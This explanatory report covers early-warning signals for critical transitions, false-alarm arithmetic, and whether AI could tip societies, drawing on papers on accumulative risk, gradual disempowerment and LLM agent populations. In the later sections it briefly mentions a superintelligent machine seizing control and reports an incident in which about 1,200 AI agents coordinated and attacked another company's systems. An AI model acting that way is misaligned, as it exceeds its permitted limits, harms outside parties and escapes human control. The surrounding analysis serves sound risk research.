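Better indicators may reduce the errors. In simulations with red noise, Morr and Boers's estimates of the recovery rate, described earlier, almost perfectly separated stable systems from those approaching a transition. They also did far better than older indicators when the data stopped well short of the threshold. But the estimates were designed for the kind of noise used in these simulations.

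Results from real records have been less encouraging. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* compared five honey bee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that researchers had treated against mites. With temperature readings every 20 minutes, the area under the curve was 0.53 for variance, 0.38 for autocorrelation and 0.66 for a falling average temperature. Ten hives are too few for a precise estimate, but variance and autocorrelation gave no advantage over checking whether the hive was getting colder.

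### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms if transitions are rare. Suppose that an agency monitors 1,000 lakes, of which 2%, or 20, are about to tip. The test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, and only 14% of the alarms are true. In general, with b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

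share of alarms that are true = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The table applies this formula to the same test at different base rates.

| Lakes about to tip | True alarms per 1,000 lakes | False alarms per 1,000 lakes | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

An alarm always multiplies the odds of a transition by h/f, which is 8 here, so the odds after an alarm depend on the odds before it. This supports the advice of Scheffer and colleagues to use the signals only where a critical transition is already suspected. The same arithmetic applies to significance tests. In an example from *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the risk that a positive finding is false rises from 26% to 76% when the prior probability of a real effect falls from 50% to 10%.

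Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few transitions. At a base rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are true only from 14% to 17%. Keeping the hit rate at 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% increases that share to 62%. The best multivariate indicator in the lake study had a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 51% on monthly data. With the same 2% base rate, only 2.4% of its alarms would be true, barely more than the base rate.

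The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, so it can't show how often a warning is false. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) warns that the area can be misleading for rare events. If transitions are rare, only the left edge of the curve, where false alarms are few, is much use in practice. Two indicators with the same area can differ greatly in that part of the curve.

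The base rate also depends on the length of the period. Far more lakes will tip within 20 years than within one, so "about to tip" means little unless the analyst specifies how soon. An alarm that covers a longer period is more likely to be right but less useful for deciding when to act.

### More series and more indicators

Monitoring more systems produces more false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. Chevalier and Grenouillet (2018), in *Global assessment of early warning signs that temperature could undergo regime shifts*, calculated five indicators for 99,944 map squares, using monthly temperatures from 1950 to 2014. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 10,000 squares would give a warning even if none was approaching a transition. Neighbouring squares have similar weather, so false alarms would tend to cluster and could look like a real regional pattern.

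Chevalier and Grenouillet describe the squares with the strongest trends as mostly true positives. They mean that the trends passed a test with a 10% error rate, not that temperature in those places later shifted. About a quarter of the squares with rising trends were in this group. It is unknown whether any of them is approaching a transition.

Using several indicators on the same system has a similar effect if any one of them can trigger an alarm. Five independent indicators that each have a 10% false-alarm rate would together give a false alarm in 41% of stable systems. Real indicators are correlated, so the increase is usually smaller. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. Ten independent yearly tests of a stable lake, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm 65% of the time.

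Chevalier and Grenouillet cite a study in which at least one of four indicators gave a signal before 14 of 16 known tipping points. If the indicators were independent and each had a 10% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a signal by chance in about a third of cases, well below 14 of 16. But a proper comparison requires the actual false-alarm rate, which can't be measured from records of known tipping points.

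Requiring indicators to agree has the opposite effect, reducing false alarms but missing more transitions. If two independent tests each have the rates in the lake example, an alarm that requires both will catch 64% of approaching transitions and wrongly flag only 1% of stable lakes. The share of alarms that are true rises from 14% to 57%.

A composite indicator, such as the index that Clements and Ozgul used, is a less strict way to require that indicators agree, because rising trends add up and conflicting ones partly cancel out. Chevalier and Grenouillet argue that this can reduce both false warnings and missed ones. In their maps, over 90% of the squares with a rising composite had rising trends in at least three of the five indicators. This agreement partly results from how they built the composite, and two of the five indicators, standard deviation and coefficient of variation, measure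 nearly the same thing.

The benefit of combining indicators depends on whether they go wrong for different reasons. More persistent shocks can raise both variance and autocorrelation, so adding the two together does not remove the false warnings those shocks cause. Clements and Ozgul used body size, which is a different kind of evidence from variance and autocorrelation.

A composite can also look more reliable than it is if researchers choose the best of many combinations on the same data they use to test it. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reduces this risk by tuning a composite on a simulated genetic switch with several kinds of noise, then testing it on data from real microbes. The composite was designed for fold bifurcations, so it may not work for other kinds of transition.

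### When to act on a doubtful alarm

An alarm that is probably false may still justify a precaution. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* illustrates this with a criminal suspect who shares a trait with the culprit. If many other people also have the trait, the evidence is too weak for a conviction. If the trait were instead an inconclusive positive test for a deadly, highly infectious disease, the same probability would justify quarantine.

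For a lake, suppose that a precaution costs C, prevents the collapse if one is coming, and is wasted otherwise. With p for the chance of a collapse and L for the loss it would cause, the precaution is worthwhile on average if

pL > C

If losing a lake costs $20 million and 14% of alarms are true, any precaution that costs less than $2.8 million is worthwhile after an alarm. The table compares three policies for the 1,000 lakes, including the costs of precautions and lost lakes.

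| Policy | Total if a precaution costs $50,000 | Total if it costs $1 million | Total if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Act after an alarm | $86 million | $194 million | $650 million |
| Act at every lake | $50 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |

If each precaution costs 1 million dollars, acting on alarms saves more than half of the total, even though 98 of the 114 precautions are unnecessary. At 5 million, it is better to accept the losses. At 50,000, the agency should protect every lake without waiting for a warning. The warning system is therefore useful only when a precaution costs between about 90,000 and 2.8 million dollars, before counting the cost of monitoring.

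The costs also affect where to set the alarm threshold. If each precaution costs 1 million dollars, each additional lake saved is worth 19 million after paying for the precaution, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 19 false alarms for each additional hit. Boettiger and Hastings object to the usual 5% significance level because it reflects a preference for avoiding false alarms, which is dangerous when a missed catastrophe costs far more.

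An easy response to a warning can also test whether the warning is true. The hive study suggests that an imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper who can act on it. The beekeeper can open the hive with little effort, look for mites, and then decide whether to treat the colony.

If precautions prevented only half of the collapses, acting on alarms at 1 million dollars each would cost 354 million dollars in total, not much less than doing nothing. Repeated false alarms may also make farmers less willing to cooperate, an effect the table does not include. The result depends on the base rate too. If only 0.1% of the lakes were about to tip, it would be worth spending no more than about 160,000 dollars on each alarm. An agency with records of many similar lakes can estimate that rate, but it would have to guess for a system that has never tipped before.

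## The claim that AI could push societies past a threshold

Nobody has measured a threshold beyond which AI would abruptly and lastingly change a society. Researchers who warn of one rely on causal arguments, imagined scenarios and comparisons with ecosystems. The only controlled evidence of tipping comes from groups of AI agents playing simple games with one another.

### Small disruptions and a trigger

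Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, usually imagine a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a route that looks more like a critical transition. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse.

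The hypothesis has four premises. Many AI systems cause local disruptions. Each disruption spreads through some parts of society but not others. Where those parts connect, disruptions from different sources amplify one another. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make the existing ones worse.

The last two premises depend on feedback loops. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, the citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In another, the gains from automation go mostly to people who can already afford to adapt, which widens the gap between them and everyone else.

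Kasirzadeh uses a thought experiment set in 2040 to show how the collapse might happen. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario shows that the mechanism is conceivable, but no measurement shows that AI has made societies slower to recover.

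Amplifying loops alone don't create a threshold. Suppose that each disruption sets off, on average, g further disruptions a month later. As long as g is below 1, one disruption leads to a total of

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

The total is 2 if g is 0.5 and 10 if g is 0.9, and in both cases the chain dies out. It sustains itself only if g is at least 1. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the loops are strong enough to overcome everything that normally contains a crisis, such as emergency services, courts and central banks.

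If AI slowly pushed g towards 1, the classic signals should appear. A share g of any disturbance remains after a month, so the lag-1 autocorrelation of the monthly number of disruptions is g. If the strength of random shocks stayed constant, a rise in g from 0.5 to 0.9 would roughly quadruple the variance. The date of the collapse would still depend on the trigger, as at Lake Apopka.

Kasirzadeh cites the 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues on critical thresholds, but does not say where the thresholds lie or which early-warning signals would show that society was approaching one. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that this complexity is a reason to monitor them across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it does not show that monitoring would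 work.

### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over society without a triggering event or a hostile AI. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better or more cheaply, organisations that still rely on people will lose out to those that don't, and companies and governments will have less reason to look after people.

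The main evidence is historical. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes them less responsive to what citizens want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. The comparison is plausible, but oil states still need people to run their offices and police forces, so their history doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody to do that work.

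There are feedback loops here too. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence policy, which allows them to automate more. People who expect machines to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which makes automation more attractive. Even a remedy may backfire, because government support for people who have lost their income to AI makes them dependent on the government just when it has stopped needing them.

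It is unclear whether this process would have a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise small steps, but they describe the eventual loss as effectively irreversible and list possible tipping points as a question for future research. A change can be irreversible without being abrupt. People could lose a little influence every year for 50 years and then be unable to regain it, because they no longer had anything that institutions needed. In the landscape picture, the valley would have moved slowly and carried society along with it, so recovery would have no reason to slow down. A fold would exist only if the loops were strong enough to create two stable states, one in which institutions depend on people and one in which they don't.

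Steady automation could still have an abrupt effect. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so the trend in wages alone would look good until the fall began. Because wages in this model follow the progress of automation, the collapse involves no loss of stability. Tracking how many tasks still require people would therefore give a better warning than fluctuations in wages.

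### Boundaries without numbers

Thomä and Caldecott, two researchers in sustainable finance, have made the most explicit claim about thresholds. In March 2026, they introduced "Silicon Boundaries", thresholds beyond which the social instability added by AI and related technologies outweighs their benefits. The idea is modelled on planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as carbon dioxide and freshwater use. They argue that crossing a Silicon Boundary could trigger irreversible tipping points.

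Their report lists over thirty boundaries in nine categories, including shared information, political stability, jobs and mental health, but gives no thresholds for any of them. One diagram shows the 1.5°C limit on global warming beside question marks for screen time, digital services and computing power. The project's website, *Silicon Boundaries* from the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, now lists 45 boundaries, but the framework is at version 0.1 and the team is still working on the thresholds.

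The thresholds may also move. According to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group press release *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), stronger regulation and better digital literacy push them further away, while weak institutions and manipulative products bring them closer. A warning may still be possible, because the recovery rate in the fold equation depends on the gap between the driver and the threshold, whichever of the two moves. If institutions adapt as fast as AI spreads, the gap stays the same and no signal should appear. But a moving threshold makes it unsafe to forecast the date of a shift by extending a trend.

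A more serious problem is that the definition combines net harm with a loss of stability. The costs of a technology can overtake its benefits gradually, without any loss of stability. For example, a teenager's fifth hour of screen time may do slightly more harm than good, and the sixth slightly more harm than the fifth. A society could also be close to a tipping point while the benefits of AI still exceeded its costs. Thomä and Caldecott cite an estimate that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26%, which is evidence of harm but not of a threshold. They acknowledge that the science is unsettled, and in one of their four scenarios the benefits of AI outweigh its harms. They reply that uncertainty about the boundaries doesn't mean there are none, which is true but doesn't show how close the boundaries are.

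### When populations of AI agents tip

With AI agents, as with yeast, researchers can create many populations and find out where they tip. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game. The agents were based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents see only their last few interactions, and their instructions don't mention a larger group. Populations of 24 agents still agreed on a single name, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

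Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that already agreed on one of two names and added "committed" agents that always used the other. With too few committed agents, the population remained mixed. Once their share reached a critical level, everyone switched. That level ranged from 2% (1 agent in 48) to 67% (16 in 24), depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. One model's agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. In experiments with human groups, the critical share was about 25%.

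*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) links these results more closely to the theory of tipping. It found that the basin of attraction of the established name shrinks as the committed minority grows, as in the approach to a critical transition. A population can also be stable against one alternative name and vulnerable to another. With one model, a committed minority of 3% could replace a certain name with a second one, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Committed agents that could not move the population directly to a name could sometimes do it by moving the population to a third name first, although fewer than 10% of these detours reduced the combined effort.

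The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on how the agents are connected. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on networks in which each agent met only its neighbours, using decision rules that earlier work had extracted from four models. On the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, the median share needed was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections.

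*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) conflicts with this finding less than the two papers' titles suggest, because the studies measured different things. In Dhayalkar's study, agents based on eight small models estimated how likely a claim was to be true, saw another agent's estimate and revised their own. In simulations of 10,000 such agents, how well connected the network was explained almost none of the differences in outcome. Passaro and colleagues also found that the network seldom affected which name a population initially settled on. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same name usually won on every network. The network did affect how easily a minority could overturn that name later.

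Dhayalkar's agents also show how a population can arrive at new beliefs by steady drift, without crossing a threshold at which a stable state disappears. Each exchange shifted the average belief slightly in the same direction, and with four of the eight models the population became confident of false claims. For example, if the average starts at 40% and rises by one percentage point per round, it reaches certainty after 60 rounds. A higher starting average only reduces the number of rounds needed.

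We can't infer much about human societies from these experiments. Ashery and colleagues state that they don't treat language models as substitutes for people. Their agents are copies of one model and gain nothing by preferring one name to another, whereas people have conflicting interests and long memories. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. The experiments also used models from early 2025 or before, and thresholds differed so much between models that newer ones could have quite different thresholds.

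The results matter more directly where society relies on groups of AI agents. Flint and colleagues give the examples of pricing software that settles on high prices and automated traders that all follow the same signal. Agents can also coordinate outside such games. Passaro and colleagues mention that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and ended up attacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that the agents coordinated, but not that they had passed a tipping point.

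The experiments measured how large a committed minority has to be to change the established name, but did not test whether slower recovery gives a warning. In the original tests, the researchers added all the committed agents at once, so there was no gradual approach to the threshold during which recovery could slow. They could test for a warning by adding committed agents one at a time and measuring how quickly the others return to the established name after a disturbance.

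### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay between AI gaining an ability and organisations using it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The delay gives legislators, employers and schools time to adapt. In a follow-up essay later that year, they added that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

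Their argument seriously challenges the accumulative hypothesis, which requires AI to weaken institutions faster than they can adapt. It also suggests that tipping through excessive speed is less likely. But the historical comparison can't establish how quickly AI is spreading. That requires adoption data. Some harms also don't depend on wide adoption, since a small group with a capable system can carry out a cyberattack.

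Slow change can still lead to a tipping point, as in shallow lakes. If AI is slowly pushing a society towards a threshold, the slow pace would give early-warning signals their best chance of working. But adaptation may hide the danger, as it did in the forest model by Bauch and colleagues.

### Which route each proposal describes

The table gives the route that fits each proposal best, although several could follow more than one.

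| Proposed shift | Route | What theory predicts beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, then a trigger causes collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Loss of stability, completed by a shock | Slower recovery and rising variance, but no date |
| A superintelligent machine suddenly seizes control | Shock | No signal |
| AI replaces workers faster than they can find other jobs | Excessive speed | Slower recovery, probably too late |
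| Institutions gradually stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Smooth change, unless feedback creates a second stable state | A steady loss of influence, without slower recovery |
| The costs of AI overtake its benefits (Thomä and Caldecott) | Differs between boundaries | Nothing in general |
| A growing minority of AI agents overturns a convention | Loss of stability | Slower recovery, if the minority grows slowly |

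Only loss of stability clearly promises the classic signals. Excessive speed can produce them too, but a simple model of the job market shows why they may be of little use. Suppose that AI eliminates jobs equal to 40% of the workforce, about the same share as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Let u be the share of people out of work, starting from zero, and v the share who lose their jobs to AI each year:

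du/dt = v − ½u(1 − u/0.2)

The last term represents people finding new jobs, which takes two years on average when few are unemployed and longer as u rises. By assumption, when u is above 20%, lost spending destroys jobs faster than people find them. The numbers are only illustrative.

If the job losses to AI are spread over 20 years, v is 2% and unemployment levels off at about 5.5%. If the same losses happen over 10 years, v is 4%. Unemployment then passes 20% after about 9.4 years and keeps rising even after AI stops replacing workers.

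In the fast case, small disturbances stop fading after about 4.7 years. That is little more than twice the initial recovery time, so an analyst would hardly have enough data to establish a trend and notice the danger. In the slow case, the recovery time also rises, from 2 years to about 4.5, although the job market never tips. With decades of data showing this rise, an analyst who relied on slower recovery as a warning could raise a false alarm.

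## Whether data on AI's social effects could carry a warning

No published study appears to have looked for slowing recovery, rising variance or flickering in data on how AI affects society. The closest precedents are the studies described earlier of electric-car adverts and Reddit's shared canvas.

Several recent papers use "early warning" in a looser sense. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) screens AI publications for research topics that are about to surge. It set the thresholds for its four criteria with data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on the following four years, but the criteria describe patterns of publication, not recovery from disturbance. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models an economy in which automation cuts workers' spending, and proposes indicators to watch in real time, including falling wages in exposed occupations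 and a repricing of loans exposed to AI. Some damage would already have occurred by the time these indicators changed. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) tests whether the volume of news and Reddit discussion about AI predicts how many people later move into AI-related jobs.

Indicators like these may well be useful, but an analyst needs past cases to learn what each one tends to precede. Critical slowing down was supposed to provide a warning without such cases.

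*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) comes closest to calculating a classic indicator. It found that the variance of several measures of writing complexity shrank after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, this variance is the spread among texts written in the same month, not how much a monthly average fluctuates around a resting level. The share of text attributed to AI grew at the same time, so the variance may have shrunk simply because more people were writing with the same tools.

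### The available records

An analyst can calculate the signals only for something that returns to a resting level after a disturbance and has been measured often, in the same way, over a long period. The table compares four candidates.

| Series | Record | Frequency | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of young US workers in AI-exposed occupations | January 2018 to June 2026 (102 months) | Monthly | Possibly before 2023, none visible since |
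| Share of US firms that use AI | Since September 2023, with a broader question since November 2025 | Every two weeks | None |
| Cryptocurrency futures | Seven crashes from 2022 to 2025 | Continuous trading | None for prices, possibly for ease of trading |
| Questions on Stack Overflow | Since 2008 | Weekly | None visible since November 2022 |

The employment record comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used it to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others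 (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

Early-warning signals need a resting level, but these data show a trend. By July 2026, employment of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had been below its year-earlier level for 34 months in a row, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*. An analyst could subtract a smoothed trend, but the remaining fluctuations might return to zero only because of the smoothing, as with the share prices discussed earlier.

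The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers may have had a resting level before ChatGPT. It shifted during the COVID-19 pandemic and was back to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The recovery took more than two years, and the pandemic lasted for much of that time. This suggests that the job market recovers slowly, but a single recovery is not enough to estimate a recovery rate.

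Economists also disagree about whether AI is the cause. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's news report *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* dates the widening gap between recent graduates and other workers to early 2021. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. It found some evidence of a link with remote work.

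These findings don't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Still, the payroll evidence is weaker than the 19% figure suggests. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with a college degree in each occupation, the relative fall was about 9 points. That adjustment could remove part of a real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach and so may reduce employment more in occupations with many graduates.

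The dispute matters for a warning because the analyst has to decide which driver to measure and where the "before" period ends. Even if AI is the driver, it is unclear when its effect began. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the payroll results, notes that the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and that other factors probably caused the earlier declines.

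The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. According to Employ America, 3.7% said they did in the earliest edition, in September 2023. Adoption has no resting level while the technology is still spreading, so it is more useful as a measure of the driver. Even then it is crude, because a firm where a few employees use a chatbot gives the same answer as one that has automated a whole department.

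No public data series appears to separate AI trading from other trading in financial markets, so an analyst has to use prices and orders that mix the two. *Where does the criticality live?* studied cryptocurrency futures, in which variance rose before every crash but also throughout ordinary periods. Volatile spells cluster, so at least one measure of variance is nearly always rising.

Markets suit the theory in one respect, because the ease of buying and selling near the current price often returns to normal within minutes or hours of a large order. An analyst could estimate this recovery rate each month and track it for years as AI trading spread. To connect slower recovery with AI, though, they would need to know what share of trades AI systems made, and exchanges would probably have to require traders to report this.

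Activity on question-and-answer sites is a measure of how much knowledge people share in public. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, had 108,563 new questions in November 2022 and 25,566 in December 2024, a drop of 76.5%, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four platforms for which ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Using data up to June 2023, it estimated that ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by 15.6%.

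The kind of question changed as well. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about the programming language Python from two years before ChatGPT to three years after it. Basic questions fell from about a third to under 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The same analysis for 2019 to 2022 showed no similar shift between common and rare topics.

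A question-and-answer site like Stack Overflow could plausibly have a tipping point. If fewer people ask questions, experts have less reason to visit, answers come more slowly, and more people leave. But ChatGPT arrived as a sudden shock, so slower recovery from small disturbances in 2021 could not have warned of it. The site has declined continuously since then, so it has had no stable level to recover to. Data from before the release could at most show whether the site was already fragile.

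### How many months a signal would need

By November 2026, a monthly series that starts in November 2022 will have 49 readings. If the true lag-1 autocorrelation is φ, an estimate from n readings has a standard error of roughly

standard error = √((1 − φ²) / n)

An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from a 24-month window has a standard error of 0.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85, which corresponds to recovery times from about two weeks to six months.

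Now suppose that the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so that recovery takes about twice as long. To separate the two values by two standard errors, each of two non-overlapping windows needs

n = 4 · [(1 − 0.5²) + (1 − 0.7²)] / (0.7 − 0.5)² = 126 months

The two windows add up to 21 years, so a series that started with ChatGPT's release would be long enough in late 2043. Even then, the estimated difference would have only about a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 247 months per window, or 41 years in total.

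With the data available in 2026, an analyst could detect only a drastic change. By comparing two 24-month windows, the analyst could distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of about 0.9, at which recovery takes more than six times as long. In the fold equation, recovery becomes that slow about 98% of the way to the threshold.

Taking readings more often has limited benefit. If the same system were measured weekly, each window would still have to cover about 83 months, and with continuous measurement about 74. Once readings are much closer together than the recovery time, each new one mostly repeats the last. A record's usefulness depends on how many separate disturbances and recoveries it contains. Stack Overflow's record from 2008 to ChatGPT's release covers about 14 years, just long enough for two windows of weekly readings.

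Researchers could also combine many series, much as Dai and colleagues combined dozens of yeast cultures. The payroll data cover more than 730 occupations. If these fluctuated independently and recovered at the same rate, six of them would supply as much information in 24 months as one does in 126. But recessions and interest rates affect many occupations at once. If the fluctuations of every pair had a correlation of 0.5, all 730 together would supply only about as much information as four independent series. Subtracting the shared movements would solve this, but the test would then miss any slowing of recovery across the job market as a whole.

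These calculations assume that the recovery rate stays constant within each window, that the trend is known exactly, and that nobody changes how the data are collected. Real series would need more months of data.

### When the measure changes

The Census Bureau's question on AI originally covered only its use in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 the bureau broadened it to cover any business function. A firm that used AI only to draft letters could switch from "no" to "yes" without doing anything differently. The old question ran for a little over two years and produced fewer than 60 readings.

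A change in a survey question's wording can produce a strong false signal. If readings vary independently around a constant level with a standard deviation of 1, and new wording adds 4 to every reading from the middle of a 24-reading window onward, the variance rises from 1 to about 5 and the autocorrelation from zero to about 0.7. An analyst who knows the date and size of the shift can subtract it. Asking both the old and new questions for a few months would show how large it is.

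Survey error can also change while the question stays the same. With a fixed sample size, the variance of the random error in a share p is proportional to p(1 − p), so it becomes about 4.5 times as large as adoption grows from 3.7% to 20%. The Stack Overflow study has the same problem because Han and colleagues classified a random sample of 30 questions a day. As the shares changed, the variance from sampling error alone would nearly double for advanced questions and fall by almost three quarters for basic ones, so the advanced series would seem to lose stability and the basic series to gain it.

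Measures of AI itself have changed as well. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2026, it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the length doubles every four months, a 20% cut amounts to less than six weeks of progress, so the trend hardly changes. But early-warning signals are calculated from deviations from a trend, and a correction that affects only recent models could change those deviations a lot.

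A reader could easily build a misleading series from the payroll study's published figures. Its successive versions reported a gap for young workers of 13%, then 16%, then 19%, but the first two figures adjust for shocks to individual firms and the last doesn't. Measured the same way, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also changed how they matched job titles to occupations and began filling in missing titles, which affect about 30% of the sample.

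The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly updates use firms with five years of records, and the five-year period moves forward each month. An analyst who copied one figure from each release would mix changes in employment with changes in the set of firms. The lab also plans to expand and reweight the sample. If each release continues to cover only five years, releases from late 2027 onward will contain no data from before ChatGPT.

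A second data source doesn't necessarily help, because its methods may change too. The gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, and *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes part of that difference to recent revisions of the population weights in a Census survey.

Year-over-year figures, like those in the monthly updates, are particularly unsuitable for measuring autocorrelation. Each figure is the sum of twelve monthly changes, eleven of which are also in the next figure. Even if the monthly changes were independent, the year-over-year figures would have an autocorrelation of 11/12, or about 0.92. The 34 consecutive months of contraction are therefore much weaker evidence of persistence than 34 consecutive monthly falls would be.

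AI can also directly change what the data measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it leads employers to post more vacancies they don't seriously intend to fill, which changes what a count of vacancies measures. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT appeared but enforced the ban imperfectly, so some later posts may not reflect what people were asking. These changes resemble the replacement of satellite sensors described in the climate section, except that they have no known date and nobody can calibrate the old measure against the new one.

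### Fast AI and slow institutions

Early-warning signals also require a driver that changes slowly compared with the system's recovery. AI has changed very fast by METR's measure. In January 2026, before the correction, METR estimated that the measure had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by others are closer to four months. Young workers' relative employment took up to 32 months to return to its pre-pandemic level, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows 256-fold in 32 months.

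This comparison exaggerates the problem, because employers respond to the AI they use, and adoption takes time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which experienced workers evaluated AI on thousands of labour-market tasks, found that AI was improving rapidly, but broadly across tasks rather than in sharp jumps at a particular task length. It concludes that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond to disruption.

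Early-warning methods work better when AI advances broadly and steadily than when it advances in jumps. But a broad advance leaves few areas of text-based work unaffected, which makes control groups like those in the water flea experiments harder to find. Comparisons between exposed and less exposed occupations will become less reliable as AI spreads.

In the fold equation, the driver must change slowly for the formula to stay within the 10% error limit used in the lake example. A steady approach must last at least 40 times the initial recovery time for the formula to hold until the recovery time doubles, and about 625 times for it to hold until the recovery time increases fivefold.

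| Initial recovery time | Shortest approach, valid until recovery time doubles | Shortest approach, valid until recovery time is five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 hours | 26 days |
| 1 week | 9 months | 12 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 years | 52 years |
| 1 year | 40 years | 625 years |

A market that recovers in an hour easily meets this condition if AI changes trading over several years. A job market that takes a year to recover meets it only if AI takes at least four decades to push it to a threshold. Schools, courts and professional training may recover even more slowly. A new university course, for example, takes several years to produce its first graduates.

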